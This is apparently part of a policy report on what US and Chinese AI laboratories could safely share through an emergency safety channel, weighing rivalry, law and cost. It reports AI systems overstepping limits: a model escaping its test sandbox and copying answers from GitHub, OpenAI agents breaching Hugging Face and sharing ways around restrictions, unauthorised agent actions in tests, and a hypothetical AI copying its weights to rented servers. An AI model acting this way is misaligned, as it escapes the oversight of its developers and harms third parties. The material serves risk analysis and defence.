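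In China, the three bodies that wrote the 2021 rules could issue a joint notice allowing a laboratory to answer a foreign emergency message immediately, provided it sent the authorities a copy at the same time. The notice could also allow laboratories to warn each other about a flaw in shared software once attackers had started to exploit it. The state-secrets authorities and the Ministry of State Security would have to agree, because permission from an internet regulator would not reassure an engineer who feared an espionage charge.

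The two governments might find it easier to approve a standard form for emergency messages than to define every permitted fact. Chinese officials could declare that a message containing only the form's fields is lawful, and the US Commerce Department could do the same for American senders. Duty officers in both countries would then need legal advice only when they wanted to add other information.

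## Would the exchange give a rival an advantage?

Some exchanges would give a rival an advantage. A list of accounts to disable contains almost nothing a rival could use in a product, but a method for getting better performance from a model could help it the same day. American opponents doubt that a channel would stay limited to harmless messages. Chinese critics are similarly suspicious of American motives, and both groups have some evidence for their concerns.

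### The American case against sharing

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China is behind the United States in models and chips, so it gains from any arrangement that slows the United States or spreads what it knows. They expect American companies to obey any rules the two countries agree on, because American courts would enforce them, and they expect Chinese companies to ignore the same rules with the Party's help.

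They criticise treaties that limit AI, and although a safety channel limits nobody, part of their argument still applies. They say that countries willing to cheat on past arms treaties learned more about the restricted weapons than countries that complied. A laboratory could gain a similar advantage from a channel by reading every notice and sending none. They also cite President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace plan of 1953, which spread civilian nuclear technology and training, some of which ended up in weapons programmes.

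Safety techniques can also improve products. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* uses this as its example of safety work that also raises performance. Better monitoring could have a similar effect, because a company that can reliably detect when an agent goes wrong can sell agents that do longer jobs with less supervision.

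Incident reports reveal what a laboratory is building. One report may reveal little that matters, but a rival with two years of monthly reports might learn when the laboratory began testing agents in large teams and which tools it gave them.

Beijing might also use talks to delay. Kimmel, who favours talks, accepts that China has reason to concede very little, because long negotiations preserve the status quo. Either government may want a dialogue mainly to look responsible. The 2015 promise not to hack for trade secrets failed, which suggests that talks can produce commitments that are not kept.

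More recent hacking has added to the distrust. In November 2025, as Dodge and Hochberg recount, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent to carry out 80–90% of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. China's premier had proposed a plan for global AI governance less than four months earlier. Opponents can fairly ask why the same state would not exploit a useful vulnerability notice.

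An American laboratory might send candid warnings and get back only what a Chinese ministry had approved. Channing Lee (2026) writes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that every Chinese institution ultimately answers to the same Party leadership, and that developers worry more about breaking rules on politically sensitive content than about distant catastrophes. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. According to Hsu, in *China’s AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don’t Panic*, the authorities have reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to some Chinese AI. Officials who can restrict that access can also decide which warnings leave the country.

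### The Chinese case against sharing

Many Chinese commentators think American safety proposals are a way to hold China back. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The account demanded that, before any substantive talks, Washington show that its own companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It also called the American idea of "control" an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies.

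These critics can quote American companies to support their case. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for cooperation with China on the pace of AI development and for keeping the chip restrictions that slow China down. China's foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had already said it was essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's.

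A company can want its rival to be both safer and slower, and the rival cannot tell which motive is behind a given message. If Anthropic warned Moonshot AI about a weakness in a new model and suggested delaying its release by two weeks, the advice might be excellent, but the delay would also help Anthropic's sales. Moonshot would find the warning easier to believe if it described the weakness and left the release date to Moonshot.

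The other Chinese worry is revealing weaknesses to a stronger rival. Bloomberg reports that Chinese officials fear someone could use Anthropic's Mythos model to attack their country, and ask why Anthropic denies them access to it for ordinary purposes. If Moonshot told an American laboratory about a flaw in Kimi, the laboratory, or an intelligence agency that obtained the notice, could develop an attack while people were still running old copies that Moonshot cannot repair. American testers can already download Kimi and look for flaws themselves, so the notice would mainly save them time, which matters a good deal in hacking.

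American laboratories are also subject to government orders. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, point to Washington's order in June that made Anthropic cut off foreign users. An American company has more room than a Chinese one to resist such orders in court, but a Chinese engineer still could not count on it to keep a secret from American officials.

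Beijing's official position is friendlier than this commentary suggests. *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* quotes the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, as saying after the September summit that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes". He also cited the planned incident channel as proof that the two can cooperate on AI. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, describes Beijing's aim as an equal seat when countries set standards. If that is right, much of the Chinese objection is about who writes the rules, and joint drafting could address it.

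### Which kinds of cooperation carry the most risk?

The most systematic attempt to answer this is *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, which 22 researchers published in 2025. They judged each area of cooperation by four risks:

- It could advance the most capable AI anywhere in the world, including its harmful abilities.
- It could help a rival catch up or pull ahead.
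- It could expose other sensitive information, such as how a country protects its power grid.
- It could give a partner an opening to cause harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then compared four areas. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and good practice, including common definitions of an AI incident. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software for safety research, and evaluations are tests of what models can do and how safely they behave. The researchers gave these ratings:

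| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

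"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that cooperation is easier on protocols and verification than on evaluations and infrastructure, but it does not rank the four further. Protocols are easier because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification can reveal more, since an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips will also see how guards protect the building. The two sides can limit this by agreeing beforehand on what an inspector may observe. The Open Skies Treaty did this for surveillance flights by limiting how sharp the cameras could be.

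When partners develop a verification tool together, one could also hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. The researchers suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws. They also warn that countries sometimes use standards to favour their own companies, although they consider such misuse by China the exception rather than the rule.

These ratings are expert judgements, and nobody has measured the risks. The researchers also did not compare the benefits of each area, so work in an area they rated low-risk could still be a waste of time. None of them worked at a Chinese institution, and a Chinese group might have worried more about exposing weaknesses to a country whose models are better at hacking.

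The paper is also about joint research, which makes it an imperfect guide to warnings. Agreeing on a blank incident form counts as work on protocols, so it carries minimal risk. But a completed form contains facts about a particular model and network, which the rating for protocols doesn't cover. Each type of message therefore needs its own assessment.

### A test protocol and an elicitation method

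A published protocol for testing whether an agent will leave its sandbox might require testers to use a machine with no internet connection, record every connection the agent attempts, and stop the test at the first unexpected one. Discussing it with DeepSeek would not advance AI in general or help DeepSeek in particular, because anyone can already read it. It contains no secrets about networks. A partner might propose a bad change, such as a weaker rule for stopping, but other engineers could see the change and reject it.

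Suppose an American laboratory discovers that its model solves 55% of a set of hacking tasks, up from 30%, when several copies check each other's work in a particular way. The laboratory needs this kind of testing, called capability elicitation, to find out how dangerous the model is. The method would advance AI in general if other developers adopted it. A rival could benefit immediately by applying it to its own model without any new training. Sharing the result would also reveal how well the American model can hack, and an attacker could use the method directly.

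The method fails on every count, so an American laboratory should keep it to itself. The researchers rate the help that evaluations as a whole would give a rival as minimal to moderate, which looks too low for a method like this. They also call elicitation techniques potentially "particularly sensitive". Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved models' answers on many tasks and which some developers later built into their products.

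Keeping the method secret also carries a risk. Without it, a Chinese laboratory might test its own model, get a score of 30%, and release weights that more skilled users could get to score 55%. The American laboratory could reduce this danger by warning that short tests with a single agent had badly underestimated its own model. The warning would hint at where to look but leave the rival to work out the method.

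### When is sharing worth the cost?

A laboratory gains from sending a notice if the harm it expects to avoid exceeds the advantage it gives away. The expected harm avoided is the damage that an accident at the rival would do to the sender, multiplied by how much the notice reduces the chance of that accident.

Suppose an accident would cost the American sender $2 billion (all figures here are invented). A notice about agents misusing a package store might give away $20 million of advantage, so it would be worth sending if it cut the chance of an accident by more than one percentage point. If sharing an elicitation method gave away $500 million of advantage, it would have to cut that chance by more than 25 points, which is hard to imagine. A government would also count the damage to everyone else in the country, so it should be willing to share more than a company would.

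Direct talks may give a rival little extra advantage, because much knowledge already spreads in other ways. Guest and colleagues point out that researchers who want to share an insight can publish it or present it at a conference, while those who want to keep it secret will probably be especially careful with a counterpart from the other country. American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do, and China has been American researchers' largest foreign partner on AI safety papers since 2017, according to the 2025 paper.

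This is more reassuring about academics than about companies, whose most valuable methods are often unpublished. Guest and colleagues suggest leaving people who build the most advanced models out of a dialogue unless it particularly needs them. A laboratory channel does need them, because they are the ones who understand the incidents, so it would have to rely more on rules about what they may say.

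Each side would also learn about the other. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, argues that talks show Americans where China is going and what has failed there. Without them, she says, the United States would lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may persuade a hawk in Washington, but it also confirms the Chinese suspicion about disclosure almost word for word. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) suggests a better aim, that each side learn what the other fears and how it is responding to those fears.

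The best reply to the opponents is that withholding safety information from a careless rival does not make it safer. The careless laboratory may also be American. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, describes how OpenAI's agents took over a defunct German software wiki in the spring of 2026 and posted there about 18,000 times, sharing ways around their restrictions. No Chinese model or engineer was involved in either this or the Hugging Face intrusion. So far, Chinese laboratories have had at least as much reason to want warnings from OpenAI as OpenAI has had to want warnings from them.

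This reply holds only if the recipient acts on what it is told. An opponent who thinks DeepSeek would ignore a notice, or study it only for clues about American models, will set *r* close to zero and see no reason to accept any loss.

### Could a channel make racing look responsible?

People who worry about safety in both countries raise a different objection. A laboratory could join a channel, mention it in every safety report and otherwise carry on as before, and the public might then think the problem was being handled. Thorbecke notes that Silicon Valley's leaders keep describing AI catastrophes while racing to build and sell the technology. A channel would give them something else to cite as evidence of their concern.

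Governments can discuss safety while continuing to compete. The September summit produced a dialogue and an incident channel, but Lee notes that neither side agreed to slow anything down, and Trump said afterwards that he still intended to outpace China. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, called communication between the two countries a "starting place" (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*).

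Laboratories would mostly use a channel to report things that have already gone wrong, which does not show that they run their tests safely. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, writes that in August Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during its tests. An emergency line would have helped to warn anyone the agents reached, but it would not have stopped the agents from acting outside the test.

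A quiet channel would also be easy to misread. A year without messages might mean that there were no incidents, that nobody noticed them, or that everyone kept quiet about them. Members could make silence about incidents harder to hide by publishing how many notices each had sent, how many drills each had failed, and how often a notice had led someone to change a test. They could also agree not to cite membership as evidence that a model is safe.

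These measures would not stop a company that is determined to use a channel for publicity. But the objection is mainly about how companies describe a channel, and keeping dangerous incidents secret from each other would not make them race any less.

### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts, including the size of the American lead. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months, while CAISI estimated a lead of about eight months over DeepSeek V4 Pro. A leak that saved a Chinese laboratory two weeks would use up about 6% of an eight-month lead, but nearly a fifth of a lead of two and a half months. But a rival that close would probably have found the idea itself soon anyway. Repeated tests that both sides accepted would narrow the range of estimates.

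Laboratories could also test whether a notice would help a rival improve its models. Before sending one, an American laboratory could give the draft to a few engineers who do not know the underlying work and ask them to improve an open-weight model for a week. A second group would do the same without the draft. If the first group's model scored clearly higher on ordinary coding or hacking tests, the laboratory would need to edit the notice. With such small groups, the test could easily miss a modest effect, but it would probably catch a notice that obviously gave too much away.

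Drills would show whether recipients act on warnings, and counting the warnings each side sends would show whether one side was only listening. To find out whether a channel makes laboratories careless, researchers could compare how laboratories isolate their tests before and after joining, though a laboratory that joined after an accident would probably have tightened its controls anyway.

It is harder to judge how far to trust the other state. Nobody outside the Ministry of State Security can say what it would do with a notice about an unrepaired flaw, and Chinese laboratories know just as little about American intelligence agencies. Years of good behaviour would be some evidence, but a spy agency might be waiting for a flaw valuable enough to exploit. A laboratory could put a harmless decoy flaw in a notice and watch whether anyone tried to use it. The two sides would have to agree in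 advance that some notices would contain decoys, because an unannounced decoy would give the recipient reason to doubt every later message.

Some positions are very hard to test against evidence. Dodge and Hochberg say China will join an arms-control arrangement only to the extent that its leaders expect a comparative advantage. On that view, China shows bad faith if it refuses a deal, and the deal is bad for America if China accepts. Chinese critics can make the same mistake by treating American secrecy as a blockade and an American offer as containment.

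People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about what matters. Someone who would accept a slightly higher risk of a catastrophe to keep China a month further behind will reject exchanges that someone with the opposite priority would welcome. They should find it easiest to agree on messages that a rival could not use to improve its models, such as a list of accounts to disable.

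## What is the smallest exchange that would still reduce catastrophic risk?

The smallest exchange that would help is probably a tested list of emergency contacts, plus an agreement to use it for short factual warnings. In two of the four scenarios below, a one-page warning could change the outcome. The other two would require laboratories to share more, and one of them, a dangerous open-weight model, would be hard to contain no matter what they shared.

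### Four questions to ask about any item

An item belongs in a minimal exchange if the receiving laboratory lacks the information and can act on it in time, and if the sending laboratory loses little by sharing it and can lawfully do so without new guidance.

An item has to pass on every question. CAISI's published scores for GLM-5.2 are harmless and lawful to send to Zhipu, but Zhipu can already read them. A working attack on an unrepaired flaw might be new to the receiver, but it could do great damage if it leaked. How soon an item must arrive depends on the danger. A company with an intruder on its servers may need a warning within minutes, while a company can use a report of a rival's near miss any time before it next runs a similar test.

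The table applies the questions to seven items, starting with those that reveal the least about the sender's models. The last column gives the rough legal position for a Chinese laboratory that is not on the Entity List.

| Item | Does the receiver lack it? | Can it act in time? | Does the sender lose little? | Lawful now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested contact list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short factual warning | Usually | Yes, if someone is on duty | Usually | Yes from America, uncertain from China |
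| Notice of a flaw both sides share | Yes, until a fix is public | Sometimes | Only if nobody leaks it | Doubtful in both directions |
| Lessons from an incident | Often | Yes | Yes, after editing | Yes from America, uncertain from China |
| Evaluation methods | Sometimes | Yes, before a release | Yes for test procedures, no for elicitation | Yes for published procedures |
| Evaluation results | Often | Sometimes | Depends on the model | Uncertain |
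| Access to models | Yes, for closed or unreleased ones | Yes, if it comes early enough | No | Uncertain |

A contact list does not reduce risk by itself, but every urgent message depends on having one. Without such a list, Anthropic had trouble reaching one of its models' victims in July 2026. Someone also has to test the list regularly, because people change jobs and a number that worked in March may go unanswered by June.

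Sharing evaluation methods can be riskier for the sender than it seems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* points out that a precise test of a dangerous skill could also guide someone trying to build a model with that skill. Sharing a procedure for isolating the test machine carries much less of this risk.

Laboratories do not have to add the items in the order the table lists them. Lessons from an incident pass the test more easily than notices of shared flaws, because a leaked lesson rarely gives anyone a way to break into a system.

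### The least that would help in four scenarios

| Scenario | Least exchange that changes the outcome | What it still could not do |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system spreads beyond its laboratory | Short factual warning | Reach server owners whom nobody knows to contact |
| Criminals steal a model's weights | Short factual warning | Recover copies that the thieves have passed on |
| A released open-weight model gives serious help with biological weapons | Evaluation results | Recall copies that people have already downloaded |
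| One attack defeats many models' safeguards | Notice of the shared flaw | Repair old open-weight copies |

Suppose first that an AI system at an American laboratory copies its weights to servers rented from several Chinese cloud companies, including Alibaba, and keeps running there. The laboratory shuts down the original and finds the rental accounts in its logs. Alibaba's cloud staff can see only some new customers, but once they have the account names they can disable the accounts within minutes. A contact list alone would not tell them which accounts to disable, and more information about the model would not help them do it faster.

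An emergency line works only if the laboratory notices the escape. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that, without much stronger regulation, only developers are likely to contain a system that actively resists control before it spreads widely. In July, OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own tests only after the attack had ended, so no emergency line could have delivered its warning in time.

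Sometimes someone other than the developer would have to report an incident. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) describes a test in which Moonshot AI's model reached the open internet and, without hacking anyone, copied the answers from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The security firm Frontier Security was testing the model and reported the escape. With an open-weight model, the person who can stop the system is often a customer or a tester, so the contact list should also include large testing firms and cloud companies.

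### Stolen weights

Running a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, so criminals who stole one would probably have to rent servers, perhaps in China. The American laboratory could send Chinese cloud companies digital fingerprints of the stolen files, along with ten odd questions that only its model answers in a particular way. The questions would be needed because the fingerprints would stop matching as soon as the thieves altered the files. If a customer of Alibaba's cloud business began selling access to a suspicious model, Alibaba's staff could use the questions to check whether it was the stolen one, without learning how the model works.

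A short warning is again the least that would help, but it would be riskier for the sender. The Chinese government would learn that an American model had been stolen, and Chinese intelligence might start looking for the weights too. The laboratory would have good reason to consult the US government first, and officials might prefer to send the warning themselves. A few hours' delay would matter less than with a spreading AI system, because the thieves would need time to set up their servers.

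Both governments have an interest in preventing such thefts, and Bessent has made keeping models away from non-state actors an aim of the official talks. Rivals could also develop common standards for protecting weights, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* suggests, while each keeps its own security arrangements secret. Such standards might prevent some thefts, whereas a warning only helps limit the damage.

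### A dangerous open-weight model

Suppose Moonshot AI releases a model, and three days later American testers discover that it gives a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. A warning without details would probably achieve little, because Moonshot would have nothing to check and might suspect a competitor of trying to spoil the launch.

Moonshot could do more with evaluation results. The testers could report the exact version of the model, the type of task, the number of attempts and the success rate, and leave out the model's dangerous answers. Moonshot's staff could repeat the test with their own questions. If they got a similar result, they could withdraw the download, ask other sites to do the same, and hold back the next version.

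None of this would recall copies that people had already downloaded, and it might advertise the model to anyone looking for such help. An earlier exchange would have been much more useful. If Moonshot had received a good test procedure two months before the release, it might have found the problem itself, and the American side would not have needed access to the unreleased model. That assumes Moonshot would have run the test properly and delayed the release after a bad result.

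### An attack on many models

Suppose a researcher at an American laboratory finds wording that defeats the safeguards of most large models. Telling Chinese laboratories only that the attack exists would worry them without showing them what to block. A notice of this shared flaw would need to describe the pattern.

With that description, a laboratory could filter requests on its own service within a day or so. It could not protect people from old open-weight copies running elsewhere, so a leak of the description would do lasting harm. The law is also least helpful here, since sharing an unpublished attack with some recipients may require an American licence, and a Chinese laboratory that finds one may not be free to tell an American rival. If criminals had already posted the attack online, a short warning with a link to the post would be enough and would avoid most of these difficulties.

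### When to send a warning

Many rules require laboratories to report an incident only after it causes harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that California's law counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it causes death, injury or property damage. Most of the European Union's reporting triggers also require harm. A laboratory that followed the legal definition could therefore know that criminals were stealing its weights and not yet have to report it.

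Under the proposal, three kinds of event would trigger an immediate alert, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, unauthorized removal of model weights, and loss of the developer's control. The list covers every scenario above except the attack on many models. The proposal compares these alerts to the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

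The argument for early notice rests on three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. The last condition is especially relevant to American and Chinese laboratories. An American developer might see its model give dangerous help to an anonymous user and never learn what that user did in another country.

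A list of triggers will not catch everything. When Gomez and colleagues tried their full set of criteria on ten incidents, they escalated a state-sponsored hacking campaign but discarded an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison. Duty officers should therefore be free to warn about something not on the list.

Lessons from earlier incidents might prevent one of these disasters, though they would not stop one that had already begun. If the laboratories want to add one thing to the contact list and the warnings, edited lessons look like the best choice.

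### Which number matters most?

A simple calculation can show what the minimum would have to achieve. All the figures here are invented. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an AI accident that does $50 billion of damage across the two countries. If it happens, there is a 30% chance that a warning arrives in time and the receiver believes it enough to act. Acting averts 20% of the damage. The expected benefit is then

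0.02 × 0.30 × 0.20 × $50 billion = $60 million a year.

If the warnings also leak information worth $5 million a year to rivals, the net benefit is $55 million. The next table changes one figure at a time and holds the others constant.

| Figure | First guess | Range | Net benefit a year across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the accident | 2% | 0.5% to 5% | $10 million to $145 million |
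| Chance that a warning arrives and the receiver believes it | 30% | 1% to 80% | –$3 million to $155 million |
| Share of damage averted | 20% | 5% to 50% | $10 million to $145 million |
| Cost of leakage | $5 million | $1 million to $20 million | $59 million to $40 million |

Within the ranges used here, only the chance that a warning arrives and the receiver believes it could turn the benefit into a loss, which would happen if that chance fell below 2.5%. Its range is the widest because the evidence conflicts. Anthropic searched its records within days of OpenAI's public statement, but China's military did not take the Pentagon's call after the 2023 balloon incident. OpenAI's slow detection in July is another reason not to rule out a very low figure.

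Laboratories can improve this number more easily than the others. Drills that raised it from 30% to 60% would add another $60 million a year to the expected benefit. Cutting leakage to zero would add only $5 million, so lawyers who spend six months removing all commercial information from a warning form may be working on the wrong problem.

Leakage matters more for access to models. Suppose letting a rival test an unreleased model cost the developer $500 million a year in lost advantage. Even if the developer acted on the results 80% of the time and averted half the damage, the benefit would be only $400 million.

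The calculation depends on an assumption about how bad a catastrophe would be. Someone who thinks AI could kill most of humanity would enter a figure far above $50 billion, and then almost any exchange that reduced the risk would be worth its cost. But if that person also thought a Chinese lead would be equally disastrous, they would raise the estimated cost of leakage too.

### What former officials think is feasible

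For Kimmel's 2026 survey, seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial dialogues rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Feasibility was the chance that a dialogue between the governments would make meaningful progress, and value was the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. The officials, who had taken part in dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, saw better than even odds of progress on only two topics.

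Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, so they differed mainly about whether it would work.

When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four topics came out ahead:

- the risk that models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- dangers from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Kimmel thinks the first three did well because experts can discuss them technically and the governments' interests mostly align. The governments could begin with a working group to exchange information they lose little by sharing, then move to closer technical cooperation.

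Biology looks less promising in the scenarios above, because a short warning would do little about a dangerous model after its release. Both findings can be right, since two governments may easily agree that nobody should get help causing a plague even if no short warning would prevent one. If so, official talks on biology would do best to focus on how developers test models before release.

The survey is too small to support a ranking of closely matched topics. If one of the seven officials had given a topic a 4 for feasibility instead of a 2, the average would have risen by nearly 0.3 on a 1-to-5 scale. Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals, so they may hold similar opinions. None of them was a current or former Chinese official. The questions were also about governments rather than laboratories, and a topic that is hard for diplomats to discuss might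 be easy for two security engineers, or the reverse.

The large gap between the groups is still informative, although years of failed talks may have made the former officials too gloomy about a new subject. Their scepticism is a reason to prefer items that work without a negotiated statement, such as a contact list.

### What the two countries' documents have in common

Kimmel took some of the topics from an earlier study, so the two are not fully independent evidence. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the earlier study, compared 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Researchers fluent in both languages picked out 430 passages and sorted them by the risk or type of rule they discussed. Two of the researchers then judged whether the two countries' views overlapped strongly, moderately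 or weakly.

The United States and China agreed more about dangers than about rules. Overlap was strong on unreliable systems and on users' lack of information about AI, moderate on dangerous capabilities and weak cybersecurity, and at least moderate on every other risk except privacy. Documents from both countries stressed the need to prevent theft of model weights, which supports including weight theft in a minimal exchange.

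Biological weapons are a more complicated case. American documents often discussed them, but a Chinese standards committee that mentioned AI's use in making chemical or biological weapons in a 2024 draft safety standard removed the mention from a later draft. Chinese testers tended to treat hazardous chemistry as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography, while Americans asked how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already do. A laboratory that shared a biology test would therefore need to explain what the test was meant to measure.

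The study found only weak overlap on disclosure, which it defines as giving information about AI systems to third parties. This need not rule out a safety channel, because most of the documents are about what a state should require of companies. A private warning to another company involves much less than a disclosure law, and it doesn't require agreement on what the public should know.

The study is also getting old. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and most of the American passages came from the executive branch, especially President Biden's order on AI, which the Trump administration later revoked. Chinese concern about loss of control may be stronger now than those documents suggest. Xiao notes that President Xi devoted one of the four parts of a July 2026 speech to AI safety and called for AI to remain under human control.

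The study's purpose is a further limit. Siddiqui and colleagues were looking for subjects on which talks might succeed, so in the version that Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in January 2025, they set aside topics that were too sensitive or tied to existing disputes. They acknowledge that talks would not necessarily do the most good where there is common ground.

### Would only an agreement on pace be enough?

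Some people think such a small exchange would not address the main danger, which is that laboratories are building more capable AI faster than anyone can learn to control it. A warning is useful if people can still stop the system. If a system were far more capable than its developers and hid its actions from them, they might have no chance to send a warning.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes an alternative called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the plan is essentially an arms-control treaty that slows the race while research on aligning and controlling AI continues. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that each country could then take the time it needs without fearing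 that the other would cut corners.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would go further. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Verification is central to their proposal because the two countries do not trust each other.

These proposals address a risk that an emergency line would barely reduce. In the calculation above, an agreement on pace could reduce the chance of the accident itself, while a warning can only limit the damage. If superintelligence is a few years away and nobody knows how to control it, reducing that chance matters far more.

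But a slowdown is also much harder to arrange, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause might use up political support and a country's lead. Such a pause could also leave the world with more computing power, so that AI would advance faster once it ended. The piece still says a simple slowdown would probably be better than none. In a reply to the AI 2040 announcement, one reader raised the concern that if both governments learned of a very efficient way to build superintelligence, each could run it in secret.

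Kimmel doubts that China would accept Plan A. Beijing may see the plan as a covert way to contain China's rise, and has been reluctant to offer the openness that arms control needs. China appears to be building towards nuclear parity with the United States instead of negotiating limits from a weaker position, and Kimmel expects it to treat AI similarly. President Trump has also rejected calls to slow down. The German Marshall Fund quotes his post that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

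The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) takes a middle position, urging the governments to use their dialogue to explore the pace of development, define urgent safety concerns and share research. The laboratories could test a contact list in a month, without waiting for the result. An agreement on pace would need something similar anyway, since inspectors who found an unexplained training run would have to ask somebody about it.

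### Would even the minimum survive a crisis?

The other objection is that calls would go unanswered in a crisis, as they have on older hotlines. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. Regular use would help but wouldn't guarantee an answer, since China has suspended long-established talks during political disputes.

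Suppose, still using invented figures, that the two countries spend two months of every year in a crisis, and that the chance of a warning getting through and leading to action falls from 30% to 2% during those months. If accidents were equally likely in every month, the chance would average about 25%, and the expected benefit would fall from $60 million to about $51 million. If half of all accidents happened during crises, the benefit would fall to $32 million. It would drop below the $5 million cost of leakage only if almost all accidents happened during crises.

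The objection is therefore weaker than it first appears for ordinary accidents, most of which have nothing to do with Taiwan or tariffs, but stronger for the worst ones. An escaped agent could do the most harm when both militaries were already on alert and officials were ready to see it as an attack. A company's warning could help remove the agent, but the government channel would have to reassure generals about American intentions, and that channel might be silent too.

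A receiver in a crisis would also be less willing to assume good faith. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. An Alibaba executive might not dare say that about an American company during a confrontation over Taiwan, but could still check the listed accounts against Alibaba's logs and disable them.
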